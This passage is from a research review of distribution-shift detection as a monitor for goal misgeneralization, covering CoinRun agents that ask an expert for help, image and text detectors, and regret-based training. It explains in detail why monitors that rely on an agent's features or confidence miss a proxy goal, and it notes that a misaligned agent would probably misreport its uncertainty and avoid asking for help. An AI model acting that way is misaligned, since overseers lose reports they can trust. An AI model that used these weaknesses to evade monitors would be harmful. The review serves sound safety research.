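| KS tests on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on an untrained autoencoder's features | 20% | 43% | 61% | – |
| Classifier trained to tell the batches apart | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The best method overall used the softmax probabilities of an ordinary classifier trained on the familiar images. It still needed large batches to detect subtle shifts. With batches of 100 images, it detected the shift 25% of the time when 10% of the images were affected, compared with 64% when all of them were.

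The tests also detected harmless shifts. In one experiment, the training photographs showed objects from one side and the new ones showed them from the other. The tests detected the difference, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new photographs. The tests even found a shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right.

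Softmax probabilities are successful at detecting shift, but they can miss the shifts that matter for detecting proxy goals. An agent that heads right with near certainty in every CoinRun level has the same output probabilities wherever the coin is, so a test on its outputs would find nothing when the coin moves. As with features that omit the coin, the test would detect the change only if the agent had the intended goal. A proxy goal could easily leave the compressed form of the inputs unchanged when the inputs shift. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen, but speculate that it is extremely unlikely unless an adversary is involved.

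### Odd features and unsure labels

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better scoring formulas will not fix these detectors. Whether an input came from a different distribution depends, by Bayes' rule, on the ratio p(x | other distribution) / p(x | training distribution). Feature distances measure whether the model's features are unusual, and output scores measure whether the model is unsure which familiar label to give. Either method can flag inputs from the training distribution or miss inputs from a different one.

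Their simplest experiment trained a network to classify airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to learn to tell dogs from cats, and its features for the two almost entirely overlapped. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. In a similar experiment, a small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks.

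Li and colleagues tested how much of the error any feature-based detector could avoid, using four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Two were convolutional networks (ResNet-18 and ResNet-50) and two were vision transformers (ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16). The shifted images came from ImageNet-OOD (other ImageNet classes), iNaturalist (plants and animals) and Textures.

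For each pair of network and dataset, they trained an oracle, a linear classifier that learns from labeled examples of both familiar and shifted features. No real detector has such labels. They treat the oracle's remaining error, 1 − AUROC, as irreducible, because the features do not separate those inputs. On the harder datasets the oracle was far from perfect. (Strictly, this is the limit for linear classifiers on one layer. A more flexible classifier, or one that used earlier layers, might do better.)

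The difference between the oracle and a real detector is error that is reducible in principle. Li and colleagues combined the familiar and shifted features, found the directions in which they vary most, and kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever number gave Mahalanobis distance the best AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average and, for the two transformers, removed nearly all of the reducible error.

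Irrelevant dimensions can make a shift much harder to detect. Suppose a network has 512 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a shift moves one of them by 5. A detector that used only that feature would have an AUROC above 0.999, but Mahalanobis distance on all 512 would have an AUROC of about 0.7, because random variation in the other 511 hides most of the change.

But choosing the right dimensions requires examples of the shift, and the choice does not transfer to other shifts. With ViT-S/16, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that dataset but made it significantly worse on Textures and iNaturalist.

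*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) independently found the same gap when it compared detectors with a labeled linear classifier in 19 settings across seven datasets. The classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector trained only on familiar data closed the gap. The gap was small for memos in a set of scanned documents, where the classifier scored 0.985 and Mahalanobis distance also did well, at 0.937. It was much larger for messages about Mac hardware in a set of newsgroup posts, where the classifier scored 0.88 and the detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60.

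An agent's features may not reveal that the coin has moved. The dog example shows that a network can fail to separate inputs when training never required it to. The oracle result shows that networks often do keep the relevant information, but in directions that a general-purpose distance doesn't emphasize. If an agent's features include the coin's position, a developer who suspected that the position mattered could use it to build a good detector.

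Output scores also fail on familiar inputs. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so a good classifier should be unsure which label to give. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC of the output scores was around 0.6. Networks were also so confident about unfamiliar pictures of stripes that every output score did about as well as chance. Across 14 networks and the three datasets, the average miss rate was above 60% for each of MSP, largest logit, entropy and energy.

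Density models avoid the confusion with labels but still estimate only p(x), one half of the ratio. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar inputs follow a bell curve centered on 0 and shifted ones follow the same curve centered on 2. A perfect model of the familiar data flags inputs far from 0 on either side, although those far to the left are almost certainly familiar. Its AUROC is about 0.86. A badly wrong model, centered far to the left, rates inputs as more likely to be shifted the farther right they are, and its AUROC is 0.92, the best possible. Li and colleagues also found, using real features, that making a density model fit the ImageNet data worse steadily improved its detection of ImageNet-OOD.

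### Larger models, ensembles and outlier exposure

Larger models help. On ImageNet-OOD, the miss rate of MSP fell from 83% for ResNet-18 to 56% for the largest network that Li and colleagues tested, a vision transformer trained on 142 million images. But even for that network, the oracle's error was above 5%, and the best detector did much worse than the oracle.

Part of the apparent benefit of more training data comes from overlap with the test. Some networks had trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD is drawn. Their detection scores rose sharply with almost no change in accuracy, because they had already learned features for the supposedly unfamiliar classes. Overlap can also lower a score. Balachandran found that a detector got an AUROC of 0.326 on the memos because they were in its own reference sample. The detector correctly scored them as familiar, but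 the benchmark counted this as an error. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the AUROC was 0.911.

Ensembles are groups of models trained on the same task, and disagreement between them is supposed to reveal unfamiliar inputs. The entropy of their average prediction splits into two parts:

total uncertainty = average entropy of the individual predictions + disagreement between them.

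Li and colleagues object that disagreement between models shrinks as familiar data accumulate, because fewer models remain plausible. With unlimited data it would disappear, which would absurdly imply that no input is unfamiliar. They tested this using a range of plausible last-layer weights, as in D3M, rather than a full ensemble. More training data made detection worse, until it was about as poor as with a single model.

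The objection is weaker when the training data fit more than one rule. If some members of an ensemble followed the coin rule and others the wall rule, they would keep disagreeing on levels where the coin has been moved, no matter how many original CoinRun levels they trained on. In practice, it is difficult to get both kinds of member. If the same training process leads every member to run to the wall, they will all agree.

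Outlier exposure also trains a model on a set of unfamiliar inputs, and rewards it for giving every class equal probability on them. It can work very well on benchmarks. Liu and colleagues used a related method that trains the energy score on outliers, and lowered their average miss rate from 33% to 3%. Li and colleagues also found improvements on most datasets with new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers used in training. The training also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes in changed conditions, such as blurred or noisy photographs.

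Adding a "none of these" class has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "none of these". The network rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

### Does a detector only need to be useful?

A detector can be useful even if all these criticisms are right. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, defend detection as a way to flag unfamiliar inputs for scrutiny and bring in human oversight, for example in medicine or autonomous driving. A detector serves this purpose if the inputs it flags are more worth checking than a random sample. It doesn't have to estimate the probability that an input came from another distribution.

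Even a poor detector can help reviewers find shifted inputs. In Li and colleagues' tests, MSP missed an average of 66.5% of the shifted images and flagged 5% of the familiar ones. At those rates, if 10% of inputs in use are shifted, MSP flags about 8% of all inputs, and about 43% of those are shifted. A reviewer who checked only flagged inputs would find shifted ones more than four times as often as one who checked at random, but would still miss about two thirds of them. Reviewing a flagged input may be worthwhile even if it is familiar, because a classifier is more likely to be wrong when it is unsure of the label.

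This defense is much weaker for goals, because an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal may be just as confident as before. Suppose the coin has moved in 10% of levels and the agent is equally confident about moving right in all of them. An output score that flags 5% of levels then flags 5% of those with moved coins and 5% of the others, so only 10% of the flagged levels have moved coins, the same as in a random sample. The detector would be more useful for noticing that an agent had lost its skills, since such an agent may well be less confident.

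Detecting shifts can also conflict with good design. Li and colleagues point out that developers build and train networks so that their predictions don't change under harmless shifts, such as an object moving to another part of the picture. They recommend first deciding whether a system should handle a shift or flag it. A CoinRun designer would want the agent to handle a moved coin, and an agent whose goal is to reach the wall appears to do so because it keeps acting smoothly and confidently.

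A detector could still be useful if distinguishing inputs happened to arrive with obvious novelty. If a new edition of the game changed both the scenery and the coin's position, an alarm about the scenery would prompt someone to watch the agent play, and they would soon notice it running past the coin. But the detector might never raise an alarm if only the coin's position changed.

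## Experiments with game-playing agents

An agent that has learned to run to the wall may stay confident when the coin moves, and its internal features may not represent the coin. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) appear to have been the first to study directly whether this happens in real agents, in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They connected several detectors to a CoinRun agent so that it could ask for help in unfamiliar situations. The agent did better with every detector than with no help, but no detector did better than asking at random.

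### A wall-seeking agent that can ask for help

The researchers used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard RL algorithm, to train a weak agent on the original levels and an expert on levels with randomly placed coins. The weak agent then played 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. At every step a detector computed a score, and if the score crossed a threshold, the expert chose the action for that step only.

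Asking for help takes a supervisor's time, but how much that matters depends on the application. Trinh and colleagues therefore left any penalty for asking out of the reward. They compared detectors that triggered requests on the same share of steps, and rated a detector higher if the agent reached the coin more often.

Five of the detectors used the agent's own outputs: its highest action probability, its highest logit, the probability of the action it chose, the logit of that action, and the entropy of its action probabilities. A PPO agent samples its actions from these probabilities, so the chosen action is not always the most likely one. The researchers set the thresholds on the original levels, so a threshold at the 20th percentile, for example, flags 20% of the steps on those levels.

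The same threshold also flagged very close to 20% of steps in the new levels, and other percentiles carried over just as exactly. When a score has the same distribution on familiar and shifted inputs, its AUROC is 0.5. Judged over all steps, then, the agent was about as sure of its actions as it had been in training. (This is not a clean measurement of AUROC, because the expert's help changed which situations the agent reached, and most steps in a level have nothing to do with the coin.)

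The steps that the detectors did flag mostly came too late. The agent most often asked for help after it had already achieved the wrong goal by reaching the right-hand wall, and rarely when it came to a coin in the middle of the level. Trinh and colleagues suggest that it asked once it had found no coin at the wall and the level had not ended. A simpler explanation would be that every successful training level ended at the wall, so the agent had never learned what to do next.

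The researchers then tried Deep SVDD, which scores how far an input lies from the center of the familiar inputs. One version used the screen image, and another used the weak agent's features, taken from the layer before its output. They expected a coin in an unusual place to get a high score. When asking for help equally often, both versions collected more coins than the five uncertainty signals, though the image version was barely better. A coin takes up very few pixels compared with the background, the ground and the monsters. The feature version asked for help throughout each level, but its requests did not correlate with a coin appearing in the middle.

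Asking for help at random, with a fixed probability at every step, clearly beat the five uncertainty signals and did about as well as Deep SVDD. Timing probably explains this. Suppose the agent spends ten steps close enough to the coin for a single expert action to change the outcome. If it asks on a random 20% of steps, it has an 89% chance of asking at least once during those ten. A detector that makes the same number of requests, but makes most of them at the wall, is much less likely to ask near the coin.

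The random baseline showed that the benefit came from having an expert act on some of the steps. There was no sign that the detectors had picked out the steps on which the coin and wall goals differ. Without that baseline, the experiment would have looked like a success for detection, because every method beat the unaided agent.

### What the agent's features leave out

To find out how much better a detector could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two more policies directly on the levels with moved coins. At each step, these policies chose whether the weak agent or the expert should act. One took the screen as input, and the other took the weak agent's features. A real monitor could not be trained this way, because that would require having the deployment levels and their rewards in advance. Both policies did far better than every detector, and they also did better than the expert playing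 alone.

The two policies succeeded in different ways. The one that took the screen as input called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that took the features as input called the expert 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. It tended to call near ledges, where the agent has to decide whether and how far to jump. A sizable share of the levels had the coin on a ledge, so calling the expert there was a good strategy for a policy that could not detect where the coin was.

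Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not represent the coin at all. That would explain why neither the uncertainty signals nor Deep SVDD on the features responded to it. The theory predicts this blind spot for monitors built on an agent's features.

The evidence for this is good but indirect. Training would have rewarded the policy that took the features as input for using the coin's position, and the other policy did use it, so the position was probably missing from those features or hard to extract. A more direct test would be to train a classifier to predict the position from the features, as Li and colleagues did with their oracle. Earlier layers might also retain information that the last layer drops. Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the coin less often than an agent blind to coins would have, which suggests that some information about the coin can survive.

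The ledge strategy also shows that a policy can choose very good moments to ask for help without detecting a shift. Ledges were common in the original levels, so the policy was not responding to anything new. A detector that responds to everything new may still ask at poor moments.

### Other games and other shifts

An overlapping team, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), ran a much larger comparison in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*. They tested 23 methods of deciding when to hand control to an expert, across 19 environments (3 grid worlds, 11 video games and 5 robot-arm tasks). The shifts were more general, such as larger mazes, harder levels or blocks in new colors. Their version of CoinRun changed the levels' difficulty, so these results concern lost skills at least as much as wrong goals.

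No method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments, and asking at random beat more sophisticated methods in several of them. Logit-based signals did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 environments, whereas Deep SVDD did better in Trinh and colleagues' experiment. As with images, the ranking of detectors seems to depend on the shift.

Developers can't tune a detector's threshold on shifted levels they don't have, so Danesh and colleagues simulated a shift. They trained a deliberately weakened agent on a small number of levels, used the fully trained agent as its expert, and picked the threshold that worked best for this pair. Choosing the threshold with full knowledge of the test environment made little difference in most cases (CoinRun was one exception). But replacing the detectors with policies trained on the test environment brought large gains in 10 of the 19 cases. The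 main problem was therefore that the detectors' rules were too simple for the decisions they had to make, not that their thresholds were poorly set.

In 15 of the 19 environments, the policies trained on the test environment did better when they had the raw observations than when they had only the agent's features or action probabilities. Danesh and colleagues infer that an agent trained only to do a task by itself does not learn to encode its own uncertainty in an easily readable form. If so, the missing coin is an example of a broader problem with monitors that rely on an agent's internal state.

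### A timer beats the detectors

*AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* (Plaut, 2026) summarizes Czempin and colleagues' follow-up to the CoinRun experiment, which was then under submission. The important change is that the expert plays the rest of the level once the agent asks for help. The baseline also changed to hand over a random share of levels at the start.

Two simple methods did best. In one, the agent asks for help when its highest action probability falls below a threshold. In the other, it asks with the same small probability at every step. Two more sophisticated methods, Deep SVDD and an ensemble, did not beat the baseline. Plaut suggests that a small yellow object changing places is a subtler shift than researchers usually design detectors to catch.

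The random baseline in the first experiment asked with a fixed probability at every step. When the handover is permanent, the chance that this baseline hands over control grows with the length of the level. At 0.2% per step, the agent asks in about 18% of levels that would last 100 steps and about 86% of those that would last 1,000. An agent that happens to pass through the coin finishes quickly and seldom asks, while one that runs past the coin and gets stuck at the wall will almost certainly ask eventually. The permanent handover may also explain why the probability threshold did better than in the first experiment, since a request at the wall still leaves the expert time to go back for the coin.

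Neither method needs to detect that the coin has moved. The timer responds to a lack of success, and it works only because, as Plaut points out, going to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. Plaut proposes changing the game so that the agent dies if it reaches the wrong goal. A request at the wall would then come too late, and the timer would help only if it went off before the agent got there.

### The case for detecting shift and acting cautiously

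Plaut still thinks that detecting unfamiliar situations is the right aim, because the alternatives look worse. Plaut argues that developers would not normally deploy a system that behaved badly in training, so if it behaves badly in use, something about its situation has probably changed. Plaut allows for exceptions, such as faults too rare to show up in training and harm that arises only when several individually safe agents interact.

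Training may not cover every situation an agent meets, because the world keeps changing and some situations may not have been possible when the agent was trained. The agent also can't be relied on to generalize correctly, because the training data may not determine what is correct. Plaut imagines a coffee-making robot that trained only on uncluttered surfaces and now finds a vase in its way. Its training data don't determine whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral. People are too few and too slow to supervise the agent constantly, and an AI supervisor might misgeneralize as well. Plaut therefore wants agents to recognize when they are uncertain or in an unfamiliar situation, ask for help, and do something safe until it arrives.

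Levels without reward information cannot determine which goal the designers want, though one published result seems to contradict this. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) describes an agent that trained on the original levels and then kept learning, without reward information, on levels where the coin had been moved. The agent reportedly went for the coin. An algorithm that succeeds this way must therefore have a built-in bias toward one kind of goal, and it will succeed elsewhere only if that bias matches what the designers want.

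Two theorems give the proposal some theoretical support. Plaut, Liévano-Karim, Zhu and Russell proved that an agent can learn safely even when mistakes are permanent, provided that it can ask a mentor for help. Both the number of requests and the reward lost relative to the mentor grow more slowly than the number of steps. If the requests grew with the square root of the number of steps, the agent would ask on 1% of the first 10,000 steps but only 0.1% of the first million. A second theorem, by Plaut and Liaw, replaces the mentor with a safe fallback such as doing nothing. The agent explores situations close to a familiar starting point, stops acting wherever it has enough evidence of harm, and always uses the fallback in situations too far from that point.

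Both theorems depend on a distance between situations. The first assumes that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to nearby ones, and that it can compute the distances perfectly. Plaut calls this unrealistic and gives an example. If the risk of cancer jumped for any spot on an X-ray larger than 3 mm, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm would be almost the same size but need different treatment, so a suitable distance measure would have to place them far apart. In CoinRun, it would have to place a level with a moved coin far from the original levels and a level with new scenery close to them. The CoinRun experiments suggest that the features of a wall-seeking agent don't provide such a measure.

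### Prompting agents to quit

Caution can help even without a detector. Plaut, Bonagiri and others tested 12 language models as agents on 144 simulated tasks involving software tools. Another language model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. The agents had no expert to call, so the researchers added a sentence to the prompt telling them they could quit at any time. A longer version also told them when they had to quit, for example if they couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely.

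| Prompt | Average change in safety | Average change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Option to quit | +0.17 | −0.01 |
| Instructions on when to quit | +0.40 | −0.03 |

The Gemini, Claude and GPT models gained 0.64 in safety on average, much more than the open-weight Llama and Qwen models, though some of them also lost more helpfulness. This improvement takes little effort to obtain. But the study covers only one benchmark and has no comparison with a prompt that only urges safety, so the gain may not come from quitting itself. The study also didn't measure how far the tasks were from the models' training, so the result supports the part of Plaut's proposal about caution but not the part about detection.

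An agent with the wrong goal might also have no reason to ask for help or quit. Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking, but replies that the approach is meant for training, not for catching misaligned agents after deployment. Designers should build an agent that is uncertain about its own objective. Such an agent has a reason to ask for help because it can learn more about that objective from the answer.

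This answer is reasonable for training, but it means accepting that requests for help are not a reliable warning from a system that has already settled on a proxy goal. A detector that uses only the inputs doesn't need the agent's cooperation, but in CoinRun the one that used the screen did no better than chance. Requests for help can also come too late from an agent that isn't hiding anything, as happened in CoinRun.

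### How many distinguishing levels training needs

Designers could also try to prevent the failure by including distinguishing inputs in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how many it takes. The α, β and C of their theorem rest on these exact definitions:

- A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal.
- A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best possible return on the intended goal by more than C.
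- A proxy-distinguishing shift is a pair of distributions in which C-distinguishing levels have probability α in training and a larger probability β in deployment. All the other levels in both are non-distinguishing.

The definition depends on how much pursuing the proxy hurts performance on the intended goal, not on how a level looks. In one game, the intended goal is for a mouse to reach a piece of cheese, and the proxy is to reach the top-left corner. If every shortest route to the corner passes over the cheese, the level is non-distinguishing even though the cheese is no longer in the corner.

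The probability of a C-distinguishing level changes by β − α between training and deployment, so the total variation between the two, on the scale from 0 to 2, is at least 2(β − α). If the distance is small, distinguishing levels can be at most slightly more common in deployment than in training. For example, if training contains none and the total variation is 0.1, they make up at most 5% of deployment. We can't infer β from a large distance, because the difference may lie entirely in levels that aren't C-distinguishing.

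The researchers built three grid-world games and varied α from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. They then tested the agents on levels that were nearly all distinguishing. The table gives the approximate share of distinguishing levels at which standard training began to produce the intended goal.

| Game | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share needed in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | 10% |
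| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

For CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that 2% was enough, but they did not test smaller shares. The change is also gradual. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues placed the cheese at 122 positions in a single maze, agents trained with a higher α reached it at more of those positions.

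In these experiments, the distance between training and deployment did not determine which goal the agent learned. When nearly all deployment levels are distinguishing, the total variation is about 2(1 − α). With α at 1%, the distance was 1.98 in all three games, but agents given standard training learned the intended goal in one game and the proxy in the other two. Raising α to 10% led agents to learn the intended goal in those two games as well, while lowering the distance only to 1.8.

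An experiment by Shah and colleagues in CoinRun supports the same point. They trained an agent on levels with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth, and it then found coins anywhere in the level. If the positions are evenly spread, the total variation between the training and test positions is 1.6, compared with 2 when the training coin is always at the far end. Four fifths of the test positions were still new to the agent, but "run to the wall" no longer earned full reward in training.

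Designers who don't know the proxy can't choose distinguishing levels by hand. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tested methods that look for levels with high regret, the gap between the agent's return and the best achievable one. An agent that pursues a proxy loses reward on distinguishing levels, so its regret there is high. The methods keep a stock of levels, estimate the regret on each, and train the agent more on those with the highest estimates. One method only replays levels that have come up in training, while another, ACCEL, also makes random edits to them.

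In most cases, the regret methods greatly increased the share of distinguishing levels that the agent trained on. With the cheese in the corner and α at 1%, they all produced the intended goal, while standard training did not. With exact regret values, ACCEL produced the intended goal in all three games at every positive α tested, down to one level in 100,000.

The methods fail when they can't find or recognize distinguishing levels. If α is zero, there are none to replay, though a version of ACCEL whose edits could create them prevented goal misgeneralization even then. Estimating regret is harder outside a small game because the best achievable return is usually unknown. The practical estimate instead used the highest return the agent had achieved on a level. In the distinguishing levels of the keys-and-chests game, chests are scarce, so the agent rarely does well by luck and the estimate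 is too low. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse there than standard training.

Unlike an input distance, regret measures how much reward the agent loses by pursuing its goal. After deployment, however, designers generally lack the reliable reward they need to compute it.

### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, try to predict an agent's preferences from a description of its training alone, without measuring how unfamiliar an input is. They trained 298 agents to move through small mazes toward a goal object with a certain color and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents trained on one goal and others on two in succession, and some mazes also contained a distractor that gave no reward.

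The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, if either. The 24 test objects included a color that had never been a goal and two entirely new shapes. Each agent played 100 episodes with each of the 276 possible pairs. Training had never specified the right choice, as in an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which a maze agent had to choose between two visual cues.

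The agents' choices were fairly coherent. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score, so that the probability of choosing one object over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs correctly predicted which object it would choose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This figure measures how consistent the agents are, not how well anyone can predict their choices from their training.

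Shape usually influenced the agents more than color did. Crosses had the most influence, and black, which was also the color of the walls, had the least. Preferences from the first stage persisted through the second, so an agent trained on blue diamonds and then on crosses still sought out blue objects and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature and left the agent with a weaker preference for the new feature.

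Brown and Young's method, latent policy gradients, reproduces these patterns with a small simulation of training. It gives each color and shape a value, and an object's value v is the sum of the two. The predicted probability that an agent reaches an object on its own is

P = eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ).

Each stage of training adjusts the values to increase P + τh(P) for the goal object, where h is the entropy of reaching the goal or not and τ is a constant that reflects how imperfectly the agents learn. The sum is highest when the goal's value, v, equals 1/τ, so every stage pushes v toward that number. A matrix determines how the change is divided among the features, with more salient features taking a larger share, and allows training on one feature to alter the value of another.

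As a simplified example, let 1/τ be 2, let any shape be four times as salient as any color, and suppose that features don't affect each other and all values start at zero. Shape then accounts for four fifths of every change.

| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamonds only | 0.40 | 1.60 | 0 |
| Red diamonds, then red crosses | 0.72 | 1.60 | 1.28 |
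| Red crosses only | 0.40 | 0 | 1.60 |

When the second stage begins, red is already worth 0.40, so the value of a red cross has to rise by only 1.60 to reach 2. The cross shape gets 1.28 of that, less than it would have without the first stage. The diamond keeps its full value because nothing in the second stage lowers it. The agent therefore values a red diamond at 2.32 and a red cross at 2.00. Given both, it would choose the diamond about 58% of the time, although its most recent training rewarded only crosses.

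The real model has 57 parameters, shared by all 298 agents. It correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of the pairs that were not near-ties, or 79.03% after removing the predicted and observed chances of reaching neither object. Both figures come from the data used to fit the model. On held-out agents, the average divergence between its predictions and the observed choices was 0.153, compared with 0.368 for treating all three outcomes as equally likely. Fitting a separate score to every object for every agent, without using training to predict the scores, gives a divergence of 0.092.

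The model also worked on kinds of training it had not been fitted to. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one training stage, its error on agents with two stages was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for guessing. This is the best evidence that the model captures something about how the preferences form.

The demonstration is still small. All the agents used the same algorithm and network design in the same kind of maze, and each training sequence was run only once. The model represents an object's value as the sum of the values of its features, which suits objects built from a color and a shape but may not suit more complicated goals.

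When a maze contains a blue cross and a red ring, its distance from the training data may be the same for two agents that would choose different objects. For example, an agent trained on red diamonds and then red crosses has seen the same mixture of mazes as one trained in the opposite order, so any distance that pools the training data is the same for both. Yet Brown and Young found that reversing the order can significantly change an agent's preferences when the goals share a feature. Order accounts for little of the overall variation, however. A version of the model that ignores it had an error of 0.155 on held-out agents, almost as low as the full version's. The larger advantage of modeling the training is that it predicts which object a particular agent will pursue, which one needs to know to anticipate goal misgeneralization.

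That prediction requires information that measuring a distance does not. The researchers fitted the model to about 82,000 combinations of agent and test maze, all outside training, so they had to build many distinguishing inputs and observe what the agents did. They also had to list the relevant features beforehand. Their list includes colors and shapes but not positions, so the model could not represent the goal of running to the wall.

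## Shift detection on text

Detectors failed to pick out the moved coins in CoinRun, even though a single program generates every level. The prompts people send to a language model vary far more than those levels. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens. Two large samples of long prompts will usually have none in common, even if they come from the same distribution, so a prompt being new is not by itself evidence of a shift.

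Text is also discrete, so it can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts the way an image can be brightened by 1%. Changing one word, as from "book the table" to "cancel the table", can reverse the right response. A detector therefore needs a measure of how similar two texts are, and the choice of measure largely determines which shifts it can detect.

### Embeddings and distance

Most detectors use an encoder, a neural network that turns a text of any length into a fixed-length list of numbers, called the text's embedding. Developers train encoders to give nearby embeddings to texts with similar meanings. If every embedding is scaled to length 1, the squared distance between two embeddings is 2(1 − c), where c is the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine of 0.95 gives a distance of about 0.32, and the maximum possible distance is 2.

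The encoder is often a separate model from the one being observed. In that case, the distances it produces can't shrink just because the observed model ignores a feature, as the CoinRun agent apparently ignored the coin.

Embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and distances in such spaces are unintuitive. Points drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 1,024 dimensions have an average distance from the center of about 32, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. Nearly all the points therefore lie in a thin shell far from the center, even though the bell curve is highest at the center. *Trust The Typical* reports this pattern for the embeddings of 10,000 safe prompts, whose distances from their mean closely followed the theoretical distribution.

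This concentration can hide a shift, much as irrelevant dimensions do for image features. Distances between pairs of points also concentrate, so a prompt's nearest neighbor may be barely closer than its farthest. Real texts form clusters, though, so their neighbors are more informative than this suggests. Mahalanobis distance helps a lot. In the same paper's comparison of 10,000 safe texts with 2,000 toxic ones, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.944, compared with 0.733 for plain distance from the mean.

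### Why perplexity misleads

A detector can avoid embeddings by measuring how well a language model predicts the text. The usual score is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p(token t | earlier tokens)),

where N is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 50 means that the model predicted the text as well as if it had been choosing among 50 equally likely tokens each time. Averaging over tokens stops long texts from appearing strange merely because they are long, but it also dilutes small changes. If one word in a 200-token prompt becomes 100 times less likely, perplexity rises by only 2.3%.

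Repetition also lowers perplexity. If a ten-token sentence has a perplexity of 50 and someone adds 20 tokens of a repeated phrase, each of which the model predicts with probability 0.9, the perplexity of the whole text falls to about 4. The odd text then appears far more familiar than the original sentence.

Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, compared perplexity with a classifier's maximum softmax probability (MSP) for detecting two kinds of shift. In a semantic shift, the features that determine the right label change, for example because new topics appear. In a background shift, only features unrelated to the label change, such as the style or the kind of product under review. MSP did better on both of their semantic shifts between datasets, and perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 background shifts. That makes sense, because a classifier's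 confidence depends mainly on the features it uses to choose a label, while perplexity depends on everything in the text.

The table gives AUROCs for two of these pairs and for three "challenge" sets built to expose weaknesses in models. The last column shows results for a simple word-counting classifier that, like Li and colleagues' oracle, trains on labeled examples of both kinds of text.

| Familiar text | Shifted text | Perplexity | MSP | Word counts |
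|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five news topics | Other news topics | 0.602 | 0.789 | 0.720 |
| Film reviews | Reviews of businesses | 0.987 | 0.575 | 0.998 |
| Film reviews | Film reviews edited to reverse the verdict | 0.535 | 0.637 | 0.775 |
| Sentence pairs | Pairs that defeat a word-overlap shortcut | 0.983 | 0.550 | 1.000 |
| Sentence pairs | Pairs that differ by an antonym | 0.045 | 0.553 | 0.973 |

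Perplexity detected the business reviews almost perfectly, although the classifier was slightly more accurate on them than on film reviews (94.4% against 93.8%). It did little better than guessing on the edited film reviews, where people had changed as few words as possible to reverse the right answer. It was almost always wrong on the antonym pairs, because the second sentence mostly repeats the first and is therefore easy to predict. Reversing the score would make it an excellent detector there, but nobody would know in advance to reverse it.

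The word-overlap pairs come closest to goal misgeneralization. The task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first. In ordinary training data, the second sentence often follows when the two share most of their words, so a model can learn to rely on word overlap instead. The challenge set consists of pairs like "The judge beside the lawyer smiled" and "The lawyer smiled", which share words although the second sentence doesn't follow. These pairs distinguish the shortcut from the intended task, but MSP barely responds to them because a model that uses the shortcut remains confident. Perplexity does detect them, but probably because the researchers generated the sentences from templates with unusual syntax. If so, similar pairs in natural prose would be much harder to detect.

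### Foreign domains and familiar ones

Embeddings made some shifts look easy to detect. In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) embedded texts with RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, and scored them by their distance from a set of newsgroup posts, using either Mahalanobis distance or distance to the nearest neighbors. With thresholds that accepted 95% of the newsgroup posts, both methods flagged every text from six of seven other datasets and missed 1% to 2% of texts from the seventh.

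Fine-tuning the model to classify the newsgroup posts made detection worse. On one of the six datasets, the best fine-tuned version missed 24.8% of the texts. Uppaal and colleagues explain that the pretrained model places each dataset in its own cluster, while fine-tuning splits the newsgroup cluster into one per class, and unfamiliar texts end up in the gaps.

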